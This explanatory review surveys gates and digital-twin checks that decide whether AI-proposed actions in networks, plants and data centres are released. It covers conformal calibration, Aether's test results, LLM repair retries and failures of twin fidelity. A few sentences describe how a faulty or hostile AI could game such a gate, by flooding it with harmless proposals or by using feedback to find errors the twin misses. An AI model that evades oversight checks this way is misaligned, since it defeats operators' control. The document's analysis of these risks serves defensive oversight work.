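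Starting with a wide radius would help more. The slack is large because the radius might have to climb from zero to *B*, with misses along the way. If it starts at *B*, the same argument gives a slack of only 1/*T*, or 0.001 after 1,000 decisions. But at 0.05 points per hit, the radius needs 1,900 decisions to come down from 100% to 5%, and the gate would block almost every useful action for most of that time.

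The guarantee rests on few assumptions. It requires a fixed step, a fixed safe region and a score for each action, which the software compares with the same radius the gate used to admit that action. It does not require exchangeable errors or an accurate twin, since a bad twin makes the radius grow until the gate refuses most actions. The choice of the maximum *B* also matters, because OpenTwin records any larger error as exactly *B*. If *B* is too low, the radius can reach it, and the software then stops counting misses, however large they are.

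The guarantee also covers only the safe region, so the bound does not count released actions that keep every load within its limit but save no energy.

### How the gate performed

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the gate, coverage stayed within four points of its target at every budget when conditions were steady. With a target of 0.90, coverage fell to 0.843 when the network drifted and to 0.852 when traffic came in bursts, so about 15% of predictions missed, above the 10% the operator had allowed.

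Those runs lasted only 27 to 35 decisions, so the radius could grow by at most 1.75 points, while the errors after the change required 3.5 to 9.6. The theorem gives no protection over so few decisions, so the shortfall does not contradict it, but this leaves an operator unprotected just after the network changes. In a separate test with errors larger than any in the calibration data, the adaptive radius reached 0.878, compared with 0.746 for a fixed radius.

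The misses did less damage than you would expect from these figures, because at every budget at least 69.6% of them occurred on steps where the gate had already refused the proposed action. On the separate 5G software stack, coverage was again 0.852, and the gate made no false approvals.

Without a gate, the energy-saving program left the safe region on 34.6% of steps in steady conditions and on 11.1% under drift. The higher rate in steady conditions is unexpected, so the two scenarios evidently differed in other ways, and these figures don't measure the effect of drift. In the drift scenario, the ungated program cut energy use by 11.1%. With the gate at its loosest budget, 0.30, the program cut energy use by 6.12%, and the gate made no false approvals.

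A larger set of 210 drift runs measured what the gate gave up. The team compared its decisions with those of an "oracle" that knew the true outcome of every action. At a budget of 0.30:

- The gate admitted 47% of the actions that were really safe.
- It kept 40% of the energy savings that the oracle could have achieved.
- Of the actions it admitted, 92.3% proved safe.

A gate that refused proposals at random could also reach a high safety figure by luck, so it matters which ones it refused. The gate admitted 26.5% of the proposals from a safe policy and a fifth of those from a cell-sleeping policy that the team trained inside the twin. It admitted 1.9% of the proposals from a policy designed to put the wrong cells to sleep, and 0.3% of those from another bad policy that always switched off the busiest cell.

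The gate distinguishes good actions from bad ones, but it still rejects more than half of the good ones, even with a budget that seems recklessly high. Tighter budgets save less, but the false-approval rate stayed within them in these tests. With a budget of 0.05 and longer runs, it was 0.16% in the worst drift scenario.

### Refusing fewer good policies

Part of the waste comes from the rule that every outcome in the prediction set must be safe. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) points out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the real outcome can fall outside the set and still be harmless. If the twin predicts a load of 45% and the real load is 35%, OpenTwin counts a large error and widens the radius, even though the lower load did no harm.

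Their method bases the margin only on underestimates of the load that make an unsafe action look safe. For each past case, software finds the unsafe action that the model rated as safest and records how far inside the limit the model had put it. With 99 past cases and a tolerance of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest of these distances. For the cell with a standard deviation of 2 points, counting only underestimates reduces the margin from 3.3 points to 2.6, so the gate could release actions up to 47.4% instead of 46.7%. In the team's experiments, the method met its safety target and allowed more actions than the standard approach.

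It would be hard to use in a live network because it requires the outcome of every candidate action, including those nobody ran. When the only unknown is something like tomorrow's demand, an operator can fill in the real figure afterwards and calculate the outcome of each action. But if cell 4 stayed awake last night, nobody measured what would have happened had it slept, and using the twin to estimate that would assume the accuracy that the calibration is supposed to test. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data.

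*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses a radius like OpenTwin's to keep robots from acting on bad predictions, but its radius starts at a calibrated maximum and adapts as observations accumulate. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. An existing method ran several models and treated disagreement between them as a warning. The models agreed but were all wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method compared predictions with the car's actual motion, detected a growing gap and steered the car away in time. An operator who runs three twins and trusts them when they agree could likewise miss an error that all three share.

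When the researchers disturbed the model of a simulated robot arm, their method left more tasks unfinished. They accept this because the arm can resume an unfinished task later but can't undo damage such as a broken vase. They also say that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### One error in how many?

OpenTwin's budget limits false approvals as a share of all decision steps, including steps where the gate refused everything and the network carried on unchanged. An operator may well misread "a budget of 10%" as meaning that at most 10% of released actions go wrong. Suppose a gate decides on 1,000 proposals, 200 of them unsafe, and releases 100 actions, 8 of which break a limit. False approvals then make up 0.8% of all decisions and 8% of released actions, and the gate has released 4% of the unsafe proposals.

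| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 8 ÷ 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Per released action | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Per unsafe proposal | 8 ÷ 200 | 4% |

If 80 of the 100 released actions had failed, the failure rate per decision would be 8%, still within a budget of 10%. OpenTwin did much better than this, with 7.7% of released actions unsafe at the 0.30 budget, but the theorem does not guarantee that measured result.

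The steps without an action can make matters worse because they are easier to predict. When no traffic moves, OpenTwin's short calculation predicts that the measurements will stay the same. A long run of these correct predictions shrinks the radius, so the margin for the next cell to go to sleep is based mostly on nights without an action.

Humbert, Gazin and colleagues study this effect in general in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025). If a method is wrong in 10% of cases and a user acts only on the half that contains all the errors, the method is wrong in 20% of the cases the user acts on. They propose updating the threshold only on the selected cases. For a gate, that would mean updating the radius only after it releases an action. This would control the error rate among released actions, which is probably the rate operators have in mind, but the radius would adjust more slowly.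 After several misses, it could also become so wide that the gate releases nothing and gets no new results that could narrow it.

The rate per unsafe proposal suits an operator who worries about a faulty or hostile AI system, because the system cannot improve this rate by flooding the gate with harmless proposals. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a gate this way for a robot that handles a bottle. The researchers collected actions that had led to spills and set the threshold so that the gate would accept at most a chosen share of such actions. Collecting examples of unsafe actions is harder outside a laboratory, since few network operators would cause a few dozen outages to calibrate a gate.

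### Who sets the budget

The operator sets OpenTwin's budget and safe region in advance, and the program that proposes actions can change neither. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the user also sets the tolerance. The method then uses data from an existing safe policy to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it.

The acceptable chance of overload depends on what each error costs, so no statistical method can set it. A sleeping site saves about 330 watts, so an hour of sleep saves roughly 7 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose an hour of overload costs the operator one euro in complaints and lost customers. Releasing the action then pays only if the chance of overload is below about 6%, or below 1% if the overload costs ten euros. Engineers can estimate the savings, but the cost to assign to an hour of overload is for the people responsible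 for the service to decide, and perhaps for a regulator if the cell carries emergency calls.

The budget is also hard to interpret without the number of decisions. A 10% budget allows about 36 false approvals a year if the gate decides once a night, and 360 an hour if it decides every second. An operator might accept the first rate but would surely reject the second.

A long-run average also doesn't show when the errors will occur. A gate that makes 10,000 decisions in a month could stay within a 10% error budget even if it made a thousand wrong decisions in a row during a festival, provided it made no other errors. This may be tolerable for saving energy, because one bad decision does little harm, the operator can wake the cell again within moments, and many small savings can outweigh the harm.

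Conformal risk control can treat some errors as worse than others. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes it, the operator gives each case a loss between 0 and 1 instead of scoring it as a hit or a miss, and software picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss within the budget. With 99 past cases and a budget of 0.10, the losses may add up to at most 9, which could be nine complete outages with a loss of 1 each or ninety brief slowdowns with a loss of 0.1 each. This method also needs exchangeable data.

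The average loss over all cases is a poor guide when one failure could outweigh everything else. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes controlling the average loss in the worst cases instead, for instance the worst 5%. This suits systems with that risk better, but as the paper acknowledges, people observe those cases least often. Standard conformal prediction needs about a million past cases to support a failure rate of one in a million.

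OpenTwin's update increases the radius only after a miss, so the gate becomes stricter only once something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when a miss means a slow video call, but in a chemical plant the first miss could be an explosion. A low budget does not fix this. The plant's operator needs protection that doesn't depend on learning from failures, such as a hard limit built into the equipment or a human who must approve the action.

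### Approvals that stop being valid

In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a survey of AI-driven network control, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) argue that checking must continue at run time because the network may change after the gate has approved an action. They separate predicting what an action will do from deciding whether to allow it under current conditions, and in their account digital twins provide only the prediction.

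Their main concern is that several AI controllers may act on one network. Suppose cell B has a load of 30%. An energy-saving program proposes putting cell A to sleep, and the twin predicts that B's load will rise to 42%. At the same moment, another program proposes moving some phones to B from a crowded cell, and the twin predicts 42% for that as well. Each action passes with 8 points to spare, but together they raise B's load to 54%. OpenTwin's radius would widen afterwards, but the overload would already have happened.

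Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each approval with the assumptions it depends on, such as "cell B is awake and below 35%". Software would monitor those conditions and recheck the action when one no longer holds. If two actions conflict, it would choose between them by criteria such as how critical each service is and how easily each action can be reversed. They leave open what to do when both services are equally critical, and how to find the assumptions behind a neural network's decision. Nobody has yet tested this early design in a network.

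The survey draws on the Simplex architecture, an older and better established idea from aircraft and other safety-critical systems. Engineers pair an advanced controller with a simple one that they trust, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the advanced one can no longer keep the system safe. For sleeping cells, the trusted controller is easy to write because it only has to wake every cell. With such a fallback, a false approval might cause a minute of poor service instead of a whole night of it, and the operator could reasonably set a looser budget. However, the fallback gives little protection if cells take several minutes to restart and the load can double in one minute.

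## Trials of complete checks on networks, process plants and data centres

Few teams have tested the whole check, from an operator's request to the decision whether to release the policy. The most detailed trial on a communications network is Aether's, which grew out of a real outage.

### The Swisscom outage

*Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Cisco and Swisscom, describes a routine change to traffic routing that went wrong even though Swisscom's engineers had tested it in a physical laboratory. Their tests did not cover a side effect on another service. The engineers also failed to copy a route metric, a number that routers use to compare routes, when they set two parts of the network to share routes. Without it, traffic went round in a loop.

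*Network Incident Network Analytics Postmortem* (Graf, 2024) describes a Swisscom incident with a similar cause, probably the same one. On 14 August 2024, engineers carried out 15 configuration steps between 00:04 and 01:12. Ten voice calls dropped, and the signalling that manages mobile subscribers failed for a time. At 01:51 the engineers reported seeing no effect on service. The operations centre did not confirm the damage until 11:12, and later analysis found service problems from three earlier maintenance windows that month. This is a problem for a gate like OpenTwin's, which becomes stricter only after misses that somebody notices.

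In a four-month proof of concept, Cisco and Swisscom ran the change through the Agentic Network Validator, evidently an early version of Aether. An engineer described the change in plain language, AI agents planned and ran tests in the twin, and the change failed. The team corrected it using the test report, and the second run passed. The team already knew that the original change was faulty and had designed the trial around that fault, although Outshift, the Cisco unit that built the system, describes the result as preventing the exact outage.

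### Eight kinds of change

Auge and colleagues later evaluated Aether more broadly, with all five of its agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. An engineer or another program supplies each change to Aether, and a human decides whether to release it, so the trial tests a pre-deployment check, but not one on AI-written policies.

A network expert, with help from generative AI, prepared eight scenarios, each with one correct and one faulty version of a change. The team phrased each request in several ways and ran every combination ten times. Aether blocked a change if any test failed. In the table, "detection" is the share of faulty runs that Aether blocked, and "precision" is the share of blocked runs that were faulty. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of correct and faulty runs.

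| Change | Detection | Precision | Good runs blocked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router maintenance | 60% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Firewall update | 90% | 0.56 | 71% |
| Access-list tidying | 100% | 0.62 | 61% |
| Packet-size consistency | 100% | 0.62 | 61% |
| Virtual network migration | 100% | 0.56 | 79% |
| Provider link migration | 100% | 0.69 | 45% |
| Route sharing between domains | 100% | 0.56 | 79% |
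| Route summarization | 100% | 0.83 | 20% |
| Average | 94% | 0.64 | 53% |

The 53% comes from the average detection and precision. Averaging the last column directly gives 56%.

In a test with equal numbers of good and faulty changes, a gate that refused every change would detect all the faulty ones with a precision of 0.50. Aether's precision was only 0.56 in three of the eight scenarios.

Detection was lowest for router maintenance, where the fault was in a backup path. Such a path carries no traffic until the main one fails, so the fault shows up only if the test plan includes that failure. Laboratory tests of an ordinary change are also likely to miss this kind of fault. Each scenario had only one faulty version, so the 94% average comes from repeated runs on only eight different faults.

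Auge and colleagues attribute many false rejections to broad test plans, some of which needed data that the twin didn't have. A long plan also gives a good change more chances to fail. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a good change 7% of the time, at least one will fail in 52% of runs. One improvement would be to add a third verdict, "could not test", so that missing data no longer counts against the change.

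Precision rises to 0.89 if a block counts only when the test for the main problem fails, which suggests that the most important tests were fairly reliable. But the researchers knew the main problem because they had introduced it. An engineer who sees one of ten tests fail on a new change doesn't know whether that test is the important one.

### Two outages replayed

Aether's headline figure of 100% detection comes from a separate trial on two past incidents at a large internet provider. Auge and colleagues used a laboratory replica with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. The replica had fewer devices than the live network but the same structure, protocols and policies.

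The first incident was a routing loop between two domains that shared routes in both directions. A wrong setting made each domain accept its own routes back as if they were new. In the second incident, engineers moved a route summary (a single announcement that covers many addresses) to a router that lacked some of the underlying routes. Other routers split traffic evenly between this router and a working one, so half of the connections failed.

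In the second case, a generic connectivity test would pass half the time, depending on which router handled the test traffic. Aether's agents used the purpose of the change to write more specific tests, such as checking that the summary route was present and that the individual routes it should replace were gone.

Aether blocked the faulty version every time in both cases. Its precision was 57% for the loop and 90% for the summary. With equal numbers of good and faulty runs, those figures imply that it also blocked about 75% of the good runs for the loop and 11% for the summary. Most of the errors occurred because the agent that looks up facts about the network wrote faulty database queries or misread the results.

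The agents' plans varied from run to run. For the loop, a quarter of the plans left out the end-to-end connectivity test, but other tests still caught the fault. Overlapping tests therefore helped detection, though they also gave good changes more ways to fail the check.

Two of the benchmark's eight scenarios involve the same kinds of fault as the replays, so the replays are not independent of the benchmark. A newer incident would be a better test. *Swisscom Network Analytics Incident Post mortem Network Anomaly Detection Analysis* (Du and Graf, 2026) reports that a configuration change on 2 July 2026 caused routing loops on 42 of Swisscom's private networks, though the analysis found no lost traffic. Aether's developers had already published their evaluation, so they could not have designed it around that fault.

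### When few changes are faulty

Half of the changes in the benchmark were faulty. In a real queue, most changes are probably fine, so a refusal would be much more likely to be a false alarm.

To see why, start with 100 faulty and 100 good changes. At 94% detection, Aether blocks 94 of the faulty ones. A precision of 0.64 means that these 94 make up 64% of all blocks, so there are about 147 blocks in total, of which 53 are good changes. Now suppose that an operator submits 1,000 changes, of which 2% are faulty, and that both blocking rates stay the same:

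| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Good changes | 518 | 462 | 980 |

Only 19 of the 537 blocks, or about 3.5%, are correct. An engineer would have to investigate roughly 28 blocks to find each real fault, and would soon have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

A pass is more informative than a failure. About one of the 463 changes that pass is faulty, or 0.26%, compared with 2% of all changes before the check. An operator could use Aether to clear about half the queue quickly and send the rest to the usual human review.

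These figures are calculated from the published averages and an assumed fault rate, not measured on a live network. Routine changes may cause fewer false alarms than the benchmark's scenarios, which the team chose partly because they were difficult. Still, Aether would need a large improvement for half of its blocks to be correct at a 2% fault rate, because it could then block only about 2% of good changes. Auge and colleagues describe the 73% average precision in the replays as acceptable overhead, but the same gate would have much lower precision in a queue where faults are rare.

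### Repeating the change on real equipment

Aether's trials compare its verdicts with an expert's answers. They don't compare the twin's predictions with what happens after release.

EANTC compared the predictions of Cisco's twin with the routing on physical equipment in a multi-vendor trial, a demonstration in which the equipment makers took part. The two matched for three kinds of change. The equipment came from Cisco, Arista, HPE, ZTE and the test-equipment maker Keysight, and the match is encouraging because a twin can easily misread another manufacturer's settings.

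But EANTC reports only one run for each kind of change. A twin that got half its predictions wrong would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting three right in a row. The engineers also chose the changes themselves, and the test didn't include a gate to accept or refuse them. The demonstration supports the prediction step for simple routing changes, but doesn't test the decision to accept or refuse a change.

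### What to do after a refusal

When the check rejects a network change, the safest response is usually to do nothing. The old configuration stays in place, and the operator loses only the benefit of the new one. In a chemical plant with a failed cooling pump, however, the temperature keeps rising while the software searches for a better plan. The plant's operator therefore needs to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what to do when they run out.

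Many systems send the reasons for a refusal back to the AI and ask it to try again. In *TopoEdge* (2026), one agent tests the configuration and cuts the logs down to a short record of the failure. It then uses this record, the failed configuration and the network layout to attempt a repair. The cycle continues until the tests pass or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, measured how feedback from Batfish affects LLM agents' repairs. They gave the agents 231 broken network configurations from the Cornetto benchmark, each with up to eight faults. The networks had up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration. The faults touched fewer than 1% of the lines on average, but could break up to half of the network's requirements. The agents could read files, edit a working copy and,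 in some runs, use Batfish to check which requirements still failed.

The team scored each repair with two ratios:

```
fix score    =  fixed  / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)
regression   =  newly broken  / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)
```

For example, if ten requirements fail at the start and the agent fixes six but breaks two others, the fix score is 6 ÷ 12 = 50% and the regression score is 2 ÷ 12 = 17%.

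| Model | Checker feedback | Fix score | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Feedback cut the new damage by 70% for GPT-5 mini and by just under half for Qwen, but did little to help the models complete the repair. GPT-5 mini even fixed less, and Asadli and colleagues suggest this was because it became more cautious. This may be a good trade for a live network, since the operator can refuse an incomplete repair but may not notice a newly broken service.

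More steps generally led to better repairs. But Qwen also broke more requirements when it had more steps, probably because it lost track of its earlier work. Models tended to use up their steps instead of finishing early, and the experiment then submitted whatever they had produced. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a live system should reject unfinished work or send it to an engineer.

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-9B are both small, so larger models may do better. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine LLMs on the same 231 cases and found that they could often diagnose a fault but struggled to produce a correct and safe repair. *NetConfArena* (2026), which tests agents on network configuration through vendors' command lines, reports that agents built on weaker models sometimes stop following the specification or give up after unexpected feedback.

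Repeated attempts also make a false approval more likely. Suppose a gate misses 6% of faulty policies, as Aether did on average, and an AI submits five faulty policies in a row. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. They are probably not independent, so the true probability could be lower or higher. The gate may catch all five versions of the same mistake, but an AI that receives detailed feedback may find a kind of mistake that the twin can't detect.

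Asadli and colleagues used the same checker for the feedback and for the final score, so their experiment could not reveal this problem. An operator could keep some tests hidden from the AI, or run the final policy on a second twin built by a different method. The operator should also count false approvals per request, because a low error rate per attempt can add up to a much higher one over several retries.

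### Recovery plans and two small heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, designed a similar loop for industrial plants. A monitoring agent detects a problem and an action agent proposes a response. A simulation predicts the result, and a validation agent checks it against the plant's limits. If the result violates a limit, a reprompting agent explains the violation and asks for another proposal. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, control goes to a cautious backup policy or a human operator.

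The first experiment used finite state machines, which map the states a system can be in and the moves allowed between them. A simple one might allow a pump to go from "fault" to "stopped", then to "starting" and then to "running", but not directly from "fault" to "running". The LLM had to find an allowed path from a faulty state to normal operation.

The paper reports 180 random machines, but its tables list 20 machines at each of ten sizes, or 200 in total. The machines had between 4 and 25 states. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3, all from 2024. The table shows the results for the largest machines, which had 25 states and 300 allowed moves.

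| Model | Valid path at first attempt | Valid path within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 25% | 30% |

Both GPT models reached 100% at every size. LLaMA gained little from the retries because it often proposed paths it had already tried, even when the prompt told it not to.

The task is easier than real fault recovery. An ordinary search algorithm can find the shortest path through a map of 25 states almost instantly, without ever using a forbidden move. The map was also a complete and correct description of the system, so a plan that passed the check was certain to be valid, whereas a real plant's twin can be wrong about whether the pump will start.

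The second experiment used two small laboratory heaters. The LLM had to keep their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the LLM with a PID controller, the standard type in industry, which sets the power from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. They also built a digital twin of the heaters because laboratory conditions varied too much from run to run.

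| Controller | Average error, real heaters | Average error, simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 degrees | 0.21 degrees |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 degrees | 0.62 degrees |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.82 degrees |
| GPT-4o-mini | not reported | 1.29 degrees |
| LLaMA 3.2 | not reported | 1.88 degrees |
| LLaMA 3 (8B) | not reported | 2.12 degrees |

GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and about three times as large on the simulated ones, though the abstract describes the LLM's performance as similar to PID's. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, but the newer GPT-4o did worse in this test. PID's error was more than three times as large on the real heaters as on the simulated ones, so the simulation made the job look much easier than it was.

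Unusually, the twin took the place of the heaters here, while the published prompts asked an LLM to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead. These calculations were often poor. The LLM ignored heat loss in one example, and in another it gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In one comparison, the correct equations gave a rise of about 0.5 degrees between 3 and 30 seconds, but the LLM predicted a rise of 3.7. A gate that relied on such predictions would often refuse safe settings, or accept settings that left the heaters too cold.

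LLaMA's proposals were among the least accurate, yet the temperature check sent back only two or three of them, compared with 13 to 39 for the GPT models. If LLaMA also checked its own proposals, as the set-up suggests, the low number probably reflects a lenient check. Ordinary software using a heat equation would have been a better check for every model.

Retries caused another problem on the real heaters, which kept running at the old setting while the LLM worked on a new one. By the time it answered, the temperatures had changed and its proposal no longer fitted them, which led to more rejections and longer delays. In the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters while the LLM worked, which a plant operator cannot do.

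The experiments did not use the design's backup policy. After the last retry, the first experiment kept the final path whether or not it was valid, and the second applied the best setting it had found. According to the abstract, removing the retry loop showed that the loop was critical for temperature control, but the results tables contain no comparison with and without it. The first-attempt figures for the state machines are the clearest evidence that retries help.

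*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that fixes several of these weaknesses. An LLM still proposes the recovery plan, but a plant simulation predicts its effects, and fixed rules check the result against safety interlocks and operating limits. In the reactor example, the LLM changes only the target values, and a PID controller keeps the process at those targets. If the system finds no acceptable plan within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. This is a much better division of work, because the plant's safety no longer depends on the LLM doing arithmetic correctly or rejecting its own plan.

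The team tested the design on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They report that the LLMs found valid recoveries quickly enough for both processes. A simulation also stood in for the plant, so the tests don't show how often an approved recovery would fail on real equipment.

### Learned cooling policies

DCVerse, the data-centre platform, handles a refusal differently. Zhang, Yan and colleagues train several AI controllers inside the twin by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries many actions and learns from a score. They keep the resulting policies in a "reservoir". While the data centre is running, the design works as follows:

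1. Software updates the twin with the latest sensor readings.
2. Each suitable policy proposes an action, such as a fan speed or water temperature.
3. The twin predicts the effect of each action.
4. If an action would break a safety limit, software replaces it with the nearest safe one.
5. Software picks the best remaining action, and an engineer can approve it, change it or switch to a cautious policy.

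Step four is called projection. Suppose the AI proposes a fan speed of 50% to save power, but the twin predicts that the servers will overheat below 55%. Projection raises the speed to 55%, so the system keeps most of the saving and doesn't need to ask the AI again. In symbols, it chooses

```
safe action  =  the action a′ in the safe set that minimises ‖a′ − a‖
```

where *a* is the original proposal and ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ is the distance between the two.

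The nearest safe action is obvious when the only setting is a fan speed, but when an action also sets a water temperature, someone has to decide how many percentage points of fan speed count as much as one degree. Projection also tends to put the action at the edge of the safe region, where a small error in the twin causes a false approval. If the servers really need 57%, the corrected speed of 55% is still too low. The software should therefore project to a point some distance inside the limit and run the new action through the twin again.

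Zhang, Yan and colleagues point out that changing a single action can also make a policy less effective, because the AI did not plan for the change. They prefer to compare whole policies in the twin before deployment. In their case study, they discarded policies that used too much energy, broke a limit or had not finished learning, then compared the rest with a conventional rule-based controller.

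A policy that controlled only the air-handling units saved 3.08% of the energy, and one that also controlled the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C and its humidity between 30% and 60% throughout the test. The researchers could see that both policies saved energy by running the fans more slowly, and that the second also used colder water, so the pumps had to move less of it. The chillers then used more power, but total power still fell. An engineer who reviews the policy can check whether this explanation makes sense for the plant.

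All of these results come from the twin, although the paper describes them as a case study on a real data centre. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, which is larger than the difference of about one point between the two policies. Some of that error cancels out when the same twin evaluates both policies, but an error that grows as the water gets colder would not.

Using one twin for both training and testing can also hide the twin's errors. If the twin underestimates how much power the chillers need to make very cold water, a learning controller will learn to use more of it. The test will then confirm the apparent saving because it contains the same error. A second model or a short trial on the plant would be a more independent check.

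Other teams working on data-centre cooling have also not tested their control strategies on a live plant. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) evaluates strategies for the Frontier supercomputer in a physics-based model, using historical data. *LC-Opt* (2025), which also uses a twin of Frontier's cooling system, proposes testing next on a small physical testbed and then in "shadow mode" in a real data centre. In shadow mode, the AI receives live readings and chooses actions, which software records but does not carry out. Engineers can then look for strange choices without risk to the servers, but they can't see what effect those choices would have had.

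### Claims from live networks

According to RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Tom Foottit of Cisco says most of Cisco's customers want AI to make recommendations they can validate themselves before anything acts on them. Aether's design likewise gives a human the final decision.

The Indonesian operator IOH and Huawei describe a more automated system in *Trusted Autonomous Intervention* (Baldock, 2026), an article they contributed to an industry news site. They report that the system is in live service across more than 55,000 sites. A twin mirrors the network, and the companies want every high-risk action to go through a simulation of its purpose, its effects and how to reverse it. They report 55% fewer incidents and 15% shorter repair times.

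The operator and the vendor reported these figures themselves, and it is hard to tell how much the twin contributed. The article says that the system "intends to verify" high-risk actions and that each one "should first be simulated", which suggests a goal more than a completed test. The same system also predicts faults, finds their causes and recommends repairs, any of which could reduce incidents without a twin. To separate these effects, IOH could publish how many actions the twin blocked, how many approved actions still caused problems, and how the incident rate changed when it introduced the check.

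## Where a twin's predictions fail and how its accuracy is tested

A policy can pass every test in the twin and still cause an outage. The tests may be based on an LLM's misreading of the intent. Even with the right tests, the twin's prediction may be wrong, or the live system may not carry out the action the gate approved.

### Missing behaviour, bad data and unfamiliar conditions

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), published by the developers of a digital twin of UK airspace, lists several of the twin's errors. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while they wait. Nor can it simulate clearances (air traffic controllers' instructions to aircraft, such as "climb" or "turn left") that take effect only at a certain point. It also treats "speed greater than" as "speed equals". If a controller tells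 a pilot to fly at 250 knots or more and the pilot chooses 280, the real aircraft gains half a nautical mile a minute on one ahead at 250 knots, but in the twin the gap stays the same. After ten minutes the twin's gap is wrong by five nautical miles, which is the minimum horizontal separation in this airspace.

Other errors come from the records. Some systems log the clearance "descend when ready" as "descend now" by default, so the simulated aircraft starts down too early. Checking the radio recordings would take too long, so the team uses radar to measure how long each pilot waited and corrects the logged clearance. Two aircraft with the same callsign can look like a single aircraft moving at an impossible speed, and careless data cleaning would delete both.

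Correct data also go out of date. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a separate 5G software stack, OpenTwin took about ten seconds to detect a typical change and rebuild the twin. At that speed, the twin would be out of date 17% of the time if the network changed every minute, and 0.3% of the time if it changed every hour. These figures exclude changes the detector misses.

A twin can also be accurate and up to date but have no basis for predicting an unfamiliar situation, as when Cao and Bansal's simulated car reached a slippery surface. Keane and colleagues propose defining an "operational domain", the range of conditions in which the twin has enough data, and warning the AI when live conditions fall outside it. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a similar rule for X-ray and neutron facilities, under which control would return to a person.

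The domain is hard to define when many quantities matter. Keane and colleagues consider one method that divides each quantity into ranges and checks that every combination of ranges has enough examples. Fifteen quantities with ten ranges each give 10¹⁵ combinations, far more than any archive of flights could cover. The physics in the model helps where examples are scarce, as it does in the cooling twin.

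### Commands that report success but do nothing

In an open radio network, a control program sends commands to a base station over the standard E2 interface, and the base station acknowledges them. Zhang and colleagues tested a release of OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G stack, and found that every control handler replied "success" without calling the software that would carry out the command.

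They also found the opposite fault. A base station running srsRAN, another open-source stack, used a newer version of the E2 protocol that encodes acknowledgments differently. The base station applied the command, but the controller decoded the acknowledgment incorrectly and never notified the program that had sent the command.

Either fault can cause problems even when the check's prediction was correct. Suppose the gate approves waking cell A to relieve a crowded neighbour. If the base station does not carry out the command, the overload continues while the program treats the problem as solved. If the base station does carry it out but the program receives no confirmation, the program may send the command again. Repeating "wake cell A" is harmless, but repeating "raise the quota by ten points" could do harm by raising it twice.

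False acknowledgments also corrupt the record of the twin's accuracy. If a gate accepts them, it will compare the prediction for an action with a network in which that action never happened, and record the difference as the twin's error.

OpenTwin avoids this by checking what the scheduler does. One test told the srsRAN scheduler what percentage of its 51 blocks of radio capacity to allocate, and it allocated that share, rounded down, at every setting tried. OpenTwin reports seven interoperability faults in all, one of which crashed the shared controller and disconnected every base station. Five of the seven cannot appear when one vendor develops both the controller and the base station's software, because both sides then make the same assumptions. A simulation of radio traffic would not reveal these faults either, so an operator has to test the command path on the real equipment.

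### Small errors over many steps

A controller acts again and again, so an error that hardly matters in one prediction can matter a great deal by morning.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the twin's probability for any set of next states is within one percentage point of the real probability. Then it is possible to pair a simulated run with a real one so that, as long as they have matched so far, they take the same next step at least 99% of the time. The chance that they still match after 50 steps is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Once they separate, nothing limits how different they become. The twin's estimate of the chance of an unsafe event can therefore be wrong by as much as

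```
1 − 0.99^50  =  39.5 percentage points
```

| Steps | Largest possible error in the chance of an unsafe event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point |
| 10 | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 39.5 points |
| 100 | 63.4 points |
| 500 | 99.3 points |

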